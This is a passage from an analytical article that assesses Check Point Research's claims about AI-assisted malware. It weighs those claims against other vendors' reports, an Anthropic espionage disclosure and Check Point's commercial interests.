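This weakens Shykevich's 2023 judgement that AI-assisted malware was no better than a good programmer's. If a good programmer had used AI skilfully, the malware would probably have looked like the programmer's own work, and Shykevich's team might not have recognised AI's role in it. He was careful to limit his judgement to what his team was seeing.

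But the same blind spot doesn't show that there were many hidden cases. CPR now advises analysts to assume that AI helped to make malware even when they see no sign of it. That assumption may be sensible for a defender deciding how fast to react, but it would be a poor rule for counting AI-made malware, because no finding could contradict it.

Forums remain useful for learning what criminals buy and what disappoints them. CPR found many who wanted to run AI models on their own computers to escape the restrictions of commercial ones. One seller of hacking tools concluded that this was "more of a burden than something productive". Complaints like this are fairly believable because they don't advertise the poster's skill.

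### Outside evidence and Check Point's commercial interest

AI companies can see the prompts that criminals send through their systems, which forum analysts can't. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that a China-linked group had used its coding tool for espionage. Its researchers wrote that barriers to sophisticated attacks had "dropped substantially" (quoted in Security Boulevard's *VoidLink Represents the Future of AI-Developed Malware*, 2026). This agrees with the picture from Check Point Research (CPR), but Anthropic published no technical traces that others could check, and CPR acknowledged that independent researchers had disputed the disclosure for that reason. CPR's two-sentence July claim about AI as an operator did not include this reservation, although its summary listed China-linked espionage among the evidence.

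Several security companies gave calmer assessments. Trend Micro agreed in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* that the barrier to entry had collapsed, but predicted that criminal AI "won't explode in 2026, but it will get better". Recorded Future (2026) wrote in its review of 2025 that the year "was not a breakout year" for AI in this field. The Russian company BI.ZONE found in *Dark AI* (2026) that AI-assisted targeted attacks had nearly doubled in 2025, but considered full automation "not yet attainable". That view is compatible with the Mexican records, in which the AI did much of the work while a person kept directing it.

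Check Point earns money from the problem it describes. In the July press release, it followed its findings with advice to defenders and paired each part of the advice with one of its products. Readers must register to get the full report. The company also owns Lakera, an AI security firm whose research on weaknesses in AI infrastructure appeared in a Check Point announcement earlier in the year. In the second quarter of 2026, total revenue rose only 1%, to $674 million, while revenue from security subscriptions rose 12%, to $333 million, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Квартальна виручка Check Point досягла 674 млн дол* (2026).

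Check Point's relations with AI companies have also changed. In 2023, Shykevich pressed OpenAI to verify its users. *Check Point інтегрує передові кібертехнології OpenAU у свої продукти* (2026), in the same Ukrainian magazine, reported that by June 2026 Check Point was expanding a partnership with OpenAI and building its technology into Check Point products. In November, attackers targeted servers running Check Point's own management software, and Arghire's *Check Point Security Management Servers Hacked in AI-Assisted Campaign* (2026) described the campaign as AI-assisted. The partnership and the attack both give Check Point some reason to present attackers as formidable.

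None of this makes the findings false. CPR described the VoidLink files in detail, and Elastic examined leaked code from the same framework. The researchers also published facts that don't help sales, such as the poor results criminals got from their own AI models. Commercial interest is a better reason to doubt the broad statements in the publicity, which are harder to check and often go further than the cases support.

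### Shykevich's part in the later work

CPR published its 2025 and 2026 AI reports as a team, so their conclusions are the company's, though Shykevich may have contributed to the reports. The spokesman in the July 2026 press release was Lotem Finkelstein, the vice president in charge of CPR, who said that the "expertise barrier" between capable attackers and the rest was disappearing.

In the Reddit question-and-answer session of 28 October 2025, Amit Weigman, an AI specialist in Check Point's technology office, rather than Shykevich, made the remarks on AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Weigman said attackers were "already using AI to move faster and hit harder", and that defenders could do the same. Shykevich spoke about sharing information and about attribution. In its account of the session, Check Point quoted his comment on attribution, which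 did not mention AI, and then added its own claim that traditional labels no longer apply in an "AI-driven threat landscape".
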